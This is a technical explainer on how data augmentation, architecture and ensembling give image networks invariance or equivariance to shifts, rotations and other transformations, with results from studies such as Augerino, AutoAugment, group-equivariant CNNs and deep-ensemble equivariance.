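### When a Bayesian network becomes equivariant

A Bayesian neural network can have an exact symmetry even if none of the networks it averages has it. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) proves this for variational inference, which replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family, such as independent Gaussians over the weights.

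The argument relies on a symmetry of the weights. In a suitable convolutional network, rotating the image has the same effect as rotating the filters the other way and rearranging some later weights. If a distribution over weights gives every set of filters the same probability as its rotated versions, rotating the image only reorders the networks being averaged, so the average prediction is exactly equivariant, or invariant if the output is a class. Large ensembles of separately trained networks can have the same property.

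If the prior is symmetric, augmentation with the full set of rotations makes the training objective symmetric too. Plain gradient descent that starts from a symmetric distribution then keeps the distribution symmetric throughout training. Dong and colleagues prove this for finite groups. The guarantee does not hold for the popular optimiser AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight separately.

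Training normally starts from random values, which are not symmetric. Dong and colleagues trained on 5,000 FashionMNIST pictures, each in four rotations, and measured how often the predictions for the four versions of a test picture matched the most common prediction among them.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Augmentation alone | 79.0% | 92.7% |
| Symmetric start by averaging each filter over its rotations | 78.6% | 95.0% |
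| Symmetric start by copying a small network's filters in four rotations | 80.4% | 96.3% |

Agreement stayed below 100% partly because a program can average only a limited number of sampled networks. In a separate test, an asymmetric prior had less influence as the amount of data grew. With 500 pictures, the measured departure from equivariance was 0.057 for a symmetric prior and 0.088 for a random one. With 50,000, it was 0.033 and 0.035.

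These results concern symmetry and do not determine how confident the network should be. The proofs use a likelihood that multiplies the probabilities of all the augmented copies, which is the overcounting that Nabarro and colleagues object to.

### Why the training loss cannot choose an augmentation

Let $\eta$ denote the adjustable ranges of an augmentation, such as the largest angle of rotation. Adjusting $\eta$ together with the weights to reduce the training loss fails to find useful ranges. A flexible network can already fit the original images almost perfectly. If the transformations preserve the labels, it can fit the transformed copies as well, and the loss is no better than before. If they do not, as when a rotated 6 becomes a 9, the loss rises. No setting of $\eta$ therefore gives a lower training loss than using no augmentation. In practice, the transformed copies are usually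 harder to fit throughout training, so gradient descent shrinks the ranges towards zero.

The marginal likelihood does not have this defect. It is the constant $p(D)$ in Bayes' rule, written here with its dependence on $\eta$:

$$p(D\,|\,\eta) = \int p(D\,|\,w,\eta)\,p(w)\,dw$$

The training loss depends on the best-fitting weights, while the marginal likelihood averages the fit over all weights the prior allows. In a small example, the training set consists of one photograph and its mirror image, there are two classes, and each model gives equal prior probability to every labelling it can represent. The unrestricted model can represent all four labellings, while the invariant model can represent only the two that give both images the same label.

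| Actual labels | Best fit, unrestricted | Best fit, invariant | Marginal likelihood, unrestricted | Marginal likelihood, invariant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Different | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

When the labels in a pair agree, both models can fit them perfectly, so their training losses are equal. The invariant model has the higher marginal likelihood because it spreads its probability over fewer possible labelings. With ten such pairs, the ratio of the marginal likelihoods grows to $2^{10}$, or about 1,000 to 1. When the labels differ, the invariant model has the lower marginal likelihood.

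van der Wilk and colleagues explain the preference by splitting the data into parts:

$$p(D\,|\,\eta) = p(D_1\,|\,\eta)\;p(D_2\,|\,D_1,\eta)\;p(D_3\,|\,D_1,D_2,\eta)\cdots$$

The marginal likelihood is a product of factors, each measuring how well the earlier parts of the training set predict the next one, so it tests generalisation within the training set. In 2018 experiments on MNIST, a Gaussian process with a standard kernel had a test error of 2.15%. Learning a range of rotations reduced it only to 2.08%, but learning ranges for shifts, scaling, rotation and shear together reduced it to 1.35%. Neither required a validation set. On fully rotated digits, the learned ranges gave worse results than a fixed rotational invariance. The fixed version also had a higher marginal likelihood, so the learned ranges did worse because the optimiser had failed to maximise the objective.

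### The marginal likelihood of a deep network

A deep network's marginal likelihood is an integral over all its weights. Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations*, estimate it from the surroundings of a single setting $w_*$:

$$\log p(D\,|\,\eta) \approx \log p(D\,|\,w_*,\eta) + \log p(w_*) - \tfrac12\log\left|\tfrac{1}{2\pi}H(\eta)\right|$$

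The first two terms are the ordinary training objective. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and its determinant is large when the weights have to be set very precisely. A wider range of transformations can therefore improve the full objective if it lets the network fit the labels with less precise weights, even when the fit is somewhat worse.

The method averages the network's scores over $S$ copies of each image, as in van der Wilk and colleagues' construction, and alternates between improving the weights and improving $\eta$. Ordinary augmentation would not work here, because its likelihood is improper and must be cooled before the marginal likelihood is meaningful.

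Averaging multiplies the time and memory for each image by $S$. The full matrix $H$ would be too large to handle, with $10^{12}$ entries for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. Immer and colleagues approximate it with two smaller matrices that have two million entries in total.

### Augerino

Augerino, which Benton and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps the training loss and adds a reward for wide ranges:

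$$\text{loss}(w,\eta) = \text{cross-entropy on transformed copies} - \lambda\,\|\eta\|$$

The reward widens a range if doing so doesn't worsen the fit. Once the copies no longer match their labels, the cross-entropy rises and the widening stops. Augerino needs no matrix of second derivatives, so it takes much less computation than the marginal likelihood, but someone has to choose $\lambda$. Immer and colleagues object that this may again require a validation set, and that the result depends on how the program expresses the ranges. For example, measuring an angle in degrees instead of radians makes the same range count 57 times as much in the reward.

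They compared both methods with a network trained without augmentation, using a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and altered versions of it. They ran Augerino with its original $\lambda$ of 0.01.

| Pictures | No augmentation | Augerino | Marginal likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 74.1% | 79.0% | 84.2% |
| Randomly rotated, all angles | 54.2% | 75.4% | 79.5% |
| Randomly shifted | 69.7% | 73.7% | 79.2% |
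| Randomly scaled | 66.1% | 72.1% | 76.0% |

On the fully rotated pictures, the marginal-likelihood method needed only a tenth of the data to match the network without augmentation. With a larger network and the original pictures, the three accuracies were 85.2%, 87.7% and 92.0%. The comparison does not include the standard hand-chosen crops and flips, so it does not show whether learning the ranges works better than those. Both learning methods also average over copies at test time, which may account for part of their gain. On the scaled pictures, the marginal-likelihood method sometimes learned shifts instead of the known scaling.

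A newer method, from Matymov, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection*, learns the ranges and the weights together by maximising a lower bound on the marginal likelihood:

$$\log p(D\,|\,\eta) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\big[\log p(D\,|\,w,\eta)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

Here $q$ is an adjustable approximation to the posterior, and the last term measures how far $q$ is from the prior. In tests on images and text, Matymov and colleagues found that predicted probabilities matched actual frequencies more closely (better calibration) than with fixed augmentation or none.

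### Searching by validation accuracy

The more common approach sets aside some labelled images and chooses the augmentation that gives the best accuracy on them:

$$\eta^* = \arg\max_\eta\; \text{accuracy}_{\text{val}}\big(w^*(\eta)\big), \qquad w^*(\eta) = \arg\min_w \bar L(w;\eta)$$

This objective measures generalisation directly and needs no Bayesian machinery. Its drawback is that every candidate $\eta$ requires training a network.

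AutoAugment, which Cubuk and colleagues at Google introduced in 2018, automates the search for augmentation policies with reinforcement learning. A controller network proposes a policy, which lists pairs of operations such as shearing and colour inversion, each with a probability and a strength. A small image network is trained with that policy, and its validation accuracy is the controller's reward. The search for CIFAR-10 took about 5,000 GPU hours. The resulting policy reduced the test error to 1.5%, compared with a previous record of 2.1%.

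Immer and colleagues note that methods of this type need a large validation set to avoid overfitting to it. With 1,000 validation images and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. A search through thousands of policies whose accuracies differ by less than this will partly select policies that scored well by chance.

Its successors reduced the search and then dropped it. RandAugment (2019) has only two settings, the number of random operations per image and one strength for all of them, so a simple grid search is enough. It reached 85.0% accuracy on ImageNet, one percentage point more than the same network with basic augmentation. TrivialAugment (2021) has nothing to tune because it applies a single random operation to each image at a random strength. It still had the highest peak benefit in the 2022 exchange-rate study.

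The success of such a simple rule suggests that much of the useful knowledge is in the list of operations, which people still write. The 2025 tests of TrivialAugment on ultrasound images also suggest this.

### Measuring affinity and diversity

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues (2020) used two measures, affinity and diversity, to try to explain why some augmentations work better than others. To measure affinity, they trained a network on unaltered images only and compared its accuracy on altered and unaltered validation images. Affinity is high if the alterations barely reduce accuracy. Diversity is the final training loss with the augmentation relative to the loss without it, and is high if the altered images are hard to fit.

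Neither affinity nor diversity predicted test accuracy by itself, and the best augmentations scored well on both. One trained network is enough to measure the affinity of any number of augmentations. Measuring diversity requires a new training run for each augmentation, so calculating both takes at least as much compute as checking the validation accuracy directly.

Affinity resembles the consistency that Geiping and colleagues later measured, but it depends on what one particular network has learned to recognize. A network trained on upright photographs does badly on upside-down ones, so turning pictures upside down has low affinity even though the correct labels stay the same.

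## Which invariances trained networks acquire

Training on shifted photographs encourages a network to be invariant to shifts but does not guarantee it. A network can also become invariant to a change that nobody included in the augmentation, if the original training photographs already vary in that way. Measuring a network's invariances is the only way to know which ones it has acquired.

### Measuring invariance

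The simplest measure is how often a transformation changes the predicted class. It misses changes too small to alter the answer, so Bouchacourt and colleagues compared embeddings instead. An embedding $f(x)$ is the list of numbers that a network computes for an image just before its final classification layer. Their score for a transformation $T$ is

$$\text{Inv}_T(x) = \frac{b - d\big(f(x),\, f(Tx)\big)}{b}, \qquad b = d\big(f(x_i),\, f(Tx_j)\big)$$

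Here $d$ is the cosine distance, which is zero when two embeddings point in the same direction. The baseline $b$ is the distance between a random image and the transformed copy of another random image. If a cat image and its shifted copy are 0.1 apart and unrelated images are 0.5 apart, the score is 0.8. A score of 1 means full invariance, and 0 means the copy is as far from the original as an unrelated image. Without the baseline, a network that gave every image nearly the same embedding would seem highly invariant.

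The score describes the embedding, which may contain information that the final layer ignores. Sevetlidis (2026) makes this precise in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*. One can add a number to any network's embedding that records the cat's position, and give that number zero weight in the final layer. Every prediction stays the same, but the embedding becomes less invariant to shifts. A low score therefore does not prove that the predictions depend on the transformation. A high score does not guarantee stable predictions either, because a tiny change in the embedding can alter the prediction for an image near the boundary between two classes.

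### Splitting the random resized crop into shifts and changes of size

In 2021, Bouchacourt and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet to measure how much the crop's shifts and size changes each contribute to accuracy. They averaged the accuracies over five training runs.

| Training augmentation | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None (fixed central crop) | 63.5% |
| Central crop of random size | 67.8% |
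| Crop of fixed size at a random position | 67.9% |
| Shift of up to 30% | 69.1% |
| Shift of up to 30%, then central crop of random size | 69.3% |
| Random resized crop | 70.1% |

Shifts alone provided 5.6 of the 6.6 points gained from the full crop. This was unexpected because researchers had commonly assumed that convolution already made networks roughly invariant to shifts. The fixed-size crop helped less, probably because it could move by only 32 pixels along the image's shorter side, while the 30% shift could move the picture by up to 77 pixels in either direction.

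Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from translation and comparatively little from scale. The table only partly supports this. Changing size alone gained 4.3 points, so the effects of translation and scale overlap heavily, and either alone provides most of the benefit.

How often small crops occur also matters. Favouring small crops within the same range of 8% to 100% of the image area lowered the average crop from 54% of the image to about 16% and reduced accuracy to 63.7%, hardly better than with no augmentation. Small crops make objects look larger in training than in testing, and Bouchacourt and colleagues see a trade-off between this mismatch and the variety that teaches invariance.

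An increase in accuracy does not prove that the network became more invariant. In the exchange-rate experiments, for example, random flips helped networks trained on small datasets more than built-in flip invariance did. Bouchacourt and colleagues therefore measured invariance separately from accuracy.

### Trained and untrained networks

One study applied transformations of increasing strength to ImageNet photographs and compared a ResNet-18 and a large vision transformer, each before and after training. It also included a ResNet-18 trained without augmentation. The standard augmentation was random resized crops and horizontal flips.

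| Transformation | Effect of training on invariance | Effect of adding standard augmentation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift | Increase | Slight further increase |
| Brightness and other changes of appearance | Increase | Unclear |
| Zooming in | Same average, less variation | Almost none |
| Rotation and shear | Decrease | Unclear |

Training made both kinds of network less invariant to rotation than they had been with random weights. Most photographs are upright, so learning the labels does not require a network to treat tilted copies of an image alike, and the angle of an edge can help identify an object.

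Architecture made little difference after training. The ViT was slightly more invariant to shifts than the ResNet, even before training. Since the ResNet also acquired most of its invariances without augmentation, Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that the training data are the main source of invariance.

They reach this conclusion by elimination, since they varied the augmentation and the architecture but not the photographs. The architecture comparison is also uneven, because the ViT was much larger and more accurate (80% against 70%).

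To connect the invariances to the photographs, the researchers looked for transformations that make two pictures of the same class more alike. If dogs in ImageNet differ mainly in brightness, for example, brightening one dog picture should bring its embedding closer to that of another. No single transformation did this for every class. The best one for each class increased similarity by 3.4% on average, and 78% of these best transformations changed appearance rather than geometry. Rotation was best for textiles such as velvet, which have no right way up. The 3.4% is probably too high, because picking the best of many transformations for each class would produce some increase by chance. The more informative result is that the transformations to which training had increased invariance were also more likely to be among a class's top five.

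ImageNet photographs vary more in the size of the main object than in its position. The object typically fills between 31% and 74% of the picture, but its centre is usually close to the middle. This may explain why adding shifts helped more than adding changes in size, since shifts supply variety that the photographs lack.

Even the invariance to size is only partial. A network trained with random resized crops lost accuracy on test pictures at the smallest enlargements tested, although these were well within the range its training crops covered.

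### Why convolution gives equivariance and not invariance

When an object moves within an image, a convolutional layer's responses move with it. Bouchacourt and colleagues found this equivariance in the embeddings of an untrained ResNet-18, which changed with shifts in a consistent way across images but were not invariant to them. The untrained ViT's embeddings did not change consistently.

A CNN could turn this equivariance into invariance by summing the responses over all positions, because moving the responses does not change their sum. Many networks, including ResNets, average over positions near the end. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, prove that this makes the output exactly invariant to shifts if the network keeps every position. To save computation, however, most CNNs repeatedly discard positions,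 for example by keeping only every second value. The proof does not apply to networks that use this step, called subsampling.

The table adapts an example from their paper. A filter detects a cat's ear at one of two neighbouring positions.

| Stage | Ear at position 4 | Sum | Ear at position 3 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter response | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
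| Every second value | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Blurred first, then every second value | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 8 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 8 |
| Then subtract 5 and set negative values to 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

Without blurring, the ear disappears from the total when it falls on a discarded position. Blurring first spreads the response over several positions, so the total is preserved. In general, the sampling rate must be at least twice the highest frequency in the response, by the sampling theorem of signal processing. But nonlinear steps in the network, like the one in the last row, can restore the difference that blurring removed.

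Subsampling in InceptionResNetV2, a deep CNN, reduces the height and width of the input by a total factor of about 60 each. Exact invariance then holds only for shifts by multiples of 60 pixels in both directions, or about one shift in 3,600.

### Small shifts and rotations

Azulay and Weiss tested six pretrained CNNs by shifting 1,000 ImageNet pictures by one pixel. The shift changed one ResNet-50's prediction for 14% of ordinary crops, and for 29% of pictures when they first shrank each one and placed it on a black background. For a ResNet-50 from a different software library, the figures were 6% and 20%.

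All these networks had been trained on random crops, so their training included shifted versions of every photograph. Azulay and Weiss explain the failure by distinguishing full invariance, which applies to any image, from partial invariance, which applies only to images like those in the training set. Partial invariance is enough to reduce the training loss. In ImageNet, for example, nearly all pictures of Tibetan terriers are centred close-ups of the face, so a network can fit them without learning to recognise a small terrier in a corner.

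Their measurements support this explanation. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for test pictures very similar to training pictures, but it changed the answer nearly 30% of the time for the least similar ones. On CIFAR-10, training on shrunken and shifted pictures made a network more stable mainly on pictures altered in the same way. Even with blur added before subsampling, the answer for shrunken ImageNet pictures had a 15% chance of changing. A CNN without any subsampling was exactly invariant and about as accurate on CIFAR-10, but this design takes a lot of computation for large images.

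Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested larger changes, rotating images by up to 30 degrees and shifting them by up to about 10% of the image. They measured accuracy after a random change and after the worst of 775 combinations of rotation and shift, then repeated the test on networks trained with the same range of random changes. Standard training for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet already included random crops.

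| Images | Training | Unaltered | Random change | Worst change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | With rotations and shifts | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | With rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet | With rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |

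Augmentation nearly solved the problem on MNIST and greatly reduced it on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it raised worst-case accuracy by only 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by 10 points.

Training with augmentation minimizes the augmented risk, which averages over transformations, so the worst case is a much stricter test. A network that fails on 8 of the 775 versions of a photograph has a low average loss but still counts as wrong in the last column. Engstrom and colleagues also trained on the worst of ten random versions of each picture, which raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet to 52.8% and kept accuracy on unaltered photographs at 76.1%. The ImageNet network could therefore become much more stable than ordinary random augmentation had made it.

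These results concern CNNs from 2018 or earlier. In some settings, a learned invariance extends beyond the training range. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained small transformers to classify three-dimensional shapes given as lists of points. Networks trained on small rotations, shifts or changes of size remained approximately invariant to larger ones. Learning invariance to combinations of these transformations required more augmented copies, and learning invariance to transformations that distort angles required more still. The task is simpler than recognising shifted photographs, because a shift moves every point by the same amount and cuts nothing off at a border.

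### Invariance learned on common classes

If networks learn invariance mainly from data, a class with few photographs might still benefit from the variety in other classes. A network that learns to ignore lighting from thousands of photographs of dogs could also ignore it when classifying a rare bird. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested whether this happens.

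They used Kuzushiji-49, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, and removed examples until the largest class had 4,828 and the smallest had 5. They then gave each remaining image one random rotation. (Two other versions of the dataset varied the background or the thickness of the strokes.) Unlike augmentation, this gave the network only one version of each character, so a small class contained few different angles. They measured invariance by how much the predicted probabilities changed when they transformed a test image:

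$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,T}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\,|\,Tx)\big)\Big]$$

Departure from invariance, measured on a scale where a fully invariant classifier scores zero, was greater for classes with fewer training examples under all three transformations. Networks that were nearly invariant to rotation on common characters were far from invariant on rare ones, even though rotation works the same way for every character.

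Showing the rare classes more often during training helped but did not close the gap, since repeating the same five images adds no new angles. In another test, every class had the same number of original characters, and the large classes differed only in having more transformed versions of them. The pattern was the same, so the variety of transformations matters more than the number of originals. Zhou and colleagues changed the data themselves, so their results are more direct evidence for the role of data than the ImageNet comparison.

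Augmentation can supply the missing variety when a program can produce the transformation. For changes that are hard to program, such as new backgrounds, Zhou and colleagues trained a generative model on all the classes together and used it to alter pictures from the small classes. On German traffic signs, this raised average accuracy across classes from 64.5% to 75.2% when training already showed rare classes more often. It gave no improvement on a version of iNaturalist with over 8,000 species. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, with the usual cross-entropy loss, the hand-written operations of RandAugment did better than the generative model (45.5% against 42.7%).

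In experiments on synthetic images, *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) found that when a network moved to a new task, having the invariances that task required mattered much more than the number of training images, the architecture or the overlap between classes.

### Invariance layer by layer

The embedding score covers only the end of a network. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, measure every layer and separate equivariance from invariance. Their method compares a layer's responses to a batch of images with its responses to the transformed copies:

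1. Arrange each set of responses by position in the image.
2. Find a weighted combination of positions for the originals, $w_i$, and one for the copies, $v_i$, whose responses are as strongly correlated as possible. Call the correlation $\rho_i$.
3. Repeat to obtain $r$ such pairs, and average:

$$S_{\text{equiv}} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\rho_i, \qquad S_{\text{inv}} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\rho_i\,\big|\cos(w_i, v_i)\big|$$

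If shifting a picture only moves the responses to other positions, the correlations stay high but the weights no longer match, so the equivariance score is high and the invariance score is low.

Lin and colleagues found that equivariance fell and invariance rose with depth in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. Both patterns formed within the first 10 of 200 passes through the data. Training with small rotations, shifts and changes of size raised the deepest layer's invariance from 0.28 to 0.41 and its equivariance from 0.45 to 0.62, a larger effect than Bouchacourt and colleagues found for crops and flips on ImageNet. However, Lin and colleagues tested the same kinds of change they used in training, which favours augmentation.

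Lin and colleagues found that a ViT's invariance stayed between about 0.03 and 0.06 at all depths, while a ResNet-101 reached 0.14 at its last layer. This seems to contradict the 2021 study, but the two studies' scores measure different things. Lin and colleagues compare the responses of individual patches and leave out the class token, an extra element that gathers information from the whole image for the final decision. Patch responses can change with an object's position while the network's summary of the image stays much the same.

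A low equivariance score can also be misleading. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters found in *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) that SEIS gives low scores to some networks that are exactly equivariant but in which rotating the image mixes the outputs of different filters as well as moving them. They use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether pictures with similar responses before a rotation still have similar responses after it. Across six tasks, including image recognition and predicting fluid flow, augmentation usually raised the CKA score in the last layer, but it did not do so in the task of adding colour to grey pictures.

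CKA also has limits as a measure of equivariance. A score below 1 rules out exact equivariance only if the responses should change by a rotation or reflection of the whole response vector. A score of 1 does not show which rule the responses follow. CKA does not detect the loss of equivariance caused by subsampling, which makes CNNs sensitive to one-pixel shifts. In one test, subsampling raised a direct measure of equivariance error by 62%, and blurring before subsampling removed most of the increase.

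### Representations move along ordered paths

Augmentation also changes how a network represents unaltered photographs. In *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, He, Williams and Harvey (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with the same random starting weights but different strengths of augmentation, then gave each network the same 10,000 unaltered test images. One layer's responses form a cloud of points, one for each image.

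Two clouds can have the same shape but different orientations, because the individual units of two networks need not correspond. He and colleagues therefore centre each cloud, scale it to a standard size and rotate or reflect one to match the other as closely as possible. If $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the centred and scaled clouds written as matrices, the distance between their shapes is

$$\rho = \arccos\Big(\max_{O}\ \operatorname{tr}\big(Z_2^\top Z_1 O\big)\Big)$$

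where $O$ ranges over all rotations and reflections. The distance is zero if the clouds match exactly.

As augmentation strength increased, the shapes moved along a smooth, ordered path. With pixel noise, a linear model could accurately estimate how much noise a held-out network had trained with, using only that network's responses to unaltered images. The model was fitted to the other networks' aligned responses. The order disappeared without the rotation step, even though all the networks had started from the same weights.

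Mild augmentation changed the shape about as much as using different random starting weights did. In a test that added noise to a square patch of each image, the effect of augmentation became clearly larger once the noise's standard deviation reached about 0.2.

He and colleagues compared such paths for eight augmentations, all starting from the network trained without augmentation, and found angles of roughly 60 to 81 degrees between them. The augmentations therefore have different effects, but they partly share a direction, since two random directions in a space with so many dimensions would almost always be close to 90 degrees apart. Averaging the predictions of two networks also tended to improve accuracy more when the angle between their paths was wider. A network's place on its path does not show how invariant it is, because the method never compares an image with its transformed copy.

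## Building the assumption into the architecture instead

Augmentation trains a network to follow a symmetry but doesn't guarantee that it will. An equivariant layer builds the symmetry in by forcing some of its weights to be equal, so the network has it before training starts. Image architectures differ in how much of this structure they contain.

| Architecture | Built-in structure | Left to training |
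| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation-equivariant CNN | One filter serves every position and four orientations | Changes of size, colour and lighting |
| CNN | One filter serves every position and covers only nearby pixels | Also rotation and mirroring |
| ViT | The same operations apply to every patch | Also which patches are neighbours, and most effects of shifts |
| Fully connected network | Nothing specific to images | Everything, including which pixels are neighbours |

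A convolution is a fully connected layer in which many weights are fixed at zero and the rest are shared. *Scaling MLPs* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann, 2023) illustrates this with an image two pixels high and three wide, where a 2-by-2 filter fits at two positions. A fully connected layer with two outputs would have 12 independent weights. The convolution has only four, uses each of them twice, and sets the other four entries to zero. A fully connected network assumes so little about images that shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not affect its performance, but it would badly hurt a CNN's. The ViT's place in the order is approximate, because its attention layers use the image itself to compute how much one patch influences another.

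### A layer that is equivariant to 90-degree rotations

Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, extended convolution from shifts to rotations and reflections. For 90-degree rotations, their network works like this:

1. Store one learned filter and make four copies of it, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.
2. Slide each copy over the image. This gives four maps of responses, one for each orientation.
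3. In the next layer, use filters with four slices, one for each of those maps. To turn such a filter by 90 degrees, turn every slice and move it on to the next orientation.
4. After the last convolution, take the largest response over the four orientations.

Suppose a filter has weights of 1 in its upper row and −1 in its lower row, so it detects an edge with the bright side on top. The image is a 2-by-2 square with a bright upper row (1) and a dark lower row (0).

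| Copy of the filter | Response to the image | Response after turning the image 90° clockwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bright side on top | 2 | 0 |
| Bright side on the right | 0 | 2 |
| Bright side at the bottom | −2 | 0 |
| Bright side on the left | 0 | −2 |
| Largest response | 2 | 2 |

Turning the image moves each response to the next copy of the filter (equivariance) but leaves the largest response unchanged (invariance).

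In general, let $x(p)$ be the brightness at pixel $p$, $\psi$ the filter, and $R_r$ a turn by $r$ quarter circles. The response at orientation $r$ and position $t$ is

$$z(r,t) = \sum_p x(p)\,\psi\big(R_r^{-1}(p-t)\big)$$

Turning the image only changes the order in which pixels enter this sum. If $z'$ is the response to the image after a quarter turn, renaming the pixels gives $z'(r,t) = z(r-1,\,R_1^{-1}t)$. Each old response moves to the rotated position and the next orientation. The same argument works for later layers, so a designer can stack as many as needed.

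The extra structure requires more computation. Because later filters have four slices, Cohen and Welling halved the number of filters to keep the number of weights about the same. Each layer then has twice as many input maps and twice as many output maps, so it needs roughly four times as many multiplications.

On randomly rotated handwritten digits, an ordinary CNN had an error of 5.03%, and the equivariant version had an error of 2.28%. A third network, which discarded the orientation after every layer, had an error of 3.21%. Discarding orientation early makes each part of a digit recognisable at any angle but loses the angles between the parts. The comparison does not include an ordinary CNN trained on additional randomly rotated copies of the digits.

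Cohen and Welling did combine the two approaches on CIFAR-10. Here augmentation means horizontal flips and small shifts.

| Network | Built-in symmetry besides shifts | Error without augmentation | Error with augmentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All-CNN | None | 9.44% | 8.86% |
| All-CNN | 90° rotations | 8.84% | 7.67% |
| All-CNN | 90° rotations and mirroring | 7.59% | 7.04% |
| ResNet-44 | None | 9.45% | 5.61% |
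| ResNet-44 | 90° rotations and mirroring | 6.46% | 4.94% |

Augmentation alone worked better than built-in symmetry alone for the ResNet, but worse for All-CNN. Both networks did best with the two combined. The exact ResNet figures are uncertain, because *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) could not reproduce them. It reports errors of 13.10% without augmentation and 7.66% with it for the ordinary ResNet, and 8.06% and 5.78% for the equivariant one, so the four setups rank in the same order.

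CIFAR-10 photographs have a right way up, so the symmetry is false for whole objects. Sharing filters across orientations may still help because edges and corners occur at every angle. The additional computation may also have contributed to the gain.

Tissue under a microscope has no natural orientation, so the assumption of rotational symmetry suits it better. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) applies rotation-equivariant layers to tissue slides. The network's last layer pools over orientations to produce either a classification output that stays the same when the slide is rotated, or a map that rotates with the slide and can be used to outline regions.

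### Large ensembles become equivariant on average

Augmentation can also produce an exact symmetry in an ensemble, though not in a single network. An ensemble is a group of networks that start from different random weights, train separately and average their predictions. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proved that an infinitely large ensemble of infinitely wide networks is exactly equivariant if the networks train on every transformed version of every example.

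The proof relies on the fact that an infinitely wide network, trained with a squared loss, behaves like a kernel classifier. Its kernel $\Theta$, the neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly training on one image changes the output for another. After training for time $t$ with step size $\eta$ on images $X$ with labels $Y$, the ensemble's prediction is

$$\bar f_t(x) = \Theta(x,X)\;\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\eta\,\Theta(X,X)\,t}\big)\;Y$$

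This is a weighted vote of the training images. For a fully connected network and a label that does not change, the argument has three steps:

1. Rotating two images together leaves their similarity unchanged, so $\Theta(Tx, Tx') = \Theta(x,x')$. The random starting weights favour no pixel over another.
2. The augmented training set contains every rotation of every image, so rotating the whole set only reorders it.
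3. A rotated test image therefore has the same similarities to the training set as before, in a different order. All versions of a training image have the same label and the same weight in the vote, so the total does not change.

For example, suppose a test picture has a similarity of 0.8 to a training picture of a cat and 0.3 to that picture's mirror image. Mirroring the test picture swaps the two numbers, but their sum stays 1.1.

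The result holds at any point in training and for any input, including pictures unlike the training data. Gerken and Kessel tested this by training CNNs on rotated clothing pictures from FashionMNIST and then giving them handwritten digits. The table gives the average number of rotated versions of a digit that received the same answer as the original, counting the original.

| Method | Out of 4 rotations | Out of 8 | Out of 16 |
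| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One network with augmentation | 3.41 | 6.73 | 12.77 |
| Ensemble of 100 with augmentation | 3.85 | 7.72 | 15.24 |
| Network with built-in equivariance | 4.00 | 7.71 | 15.08 |

The built-in symmetry is imperfect beyond four rotations because a 45-degree turn does not map pixels onto pixels, so the program has to interpolate.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) removes the assumption of infinite width. Its proof uses the same weight symmetry that Dong and colleagues later used for Bayesian networks. If every starting network is as likely as its copy with rotated filters, augmented training keeps the two equally likely, so the average over all networks stays equivariant. The proof covers ordinary stochastic training with random rotations, but the architecture must allow the rotated filters. In one test, ensembles of 1,000 small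 CNNs were trained on digits and then shown CIFAR-10 images. Ensembles with symmetrically shaped filters averaged 3.89 matching answers out of 4, compared with 3.66 for those with lopsided filters.

With a finite number of networks, the average departs randomly from equivariance. This error shrinks only with the square root of the number of networks, so halving it requires four times as many training runs. Both proofs also require the transformations to form a group, which excludes crops and blur. An equivariant average can still be inaccurate. For example, the average of infinitely many untrained networks is equivariant, but its accuracy is no better than chance.

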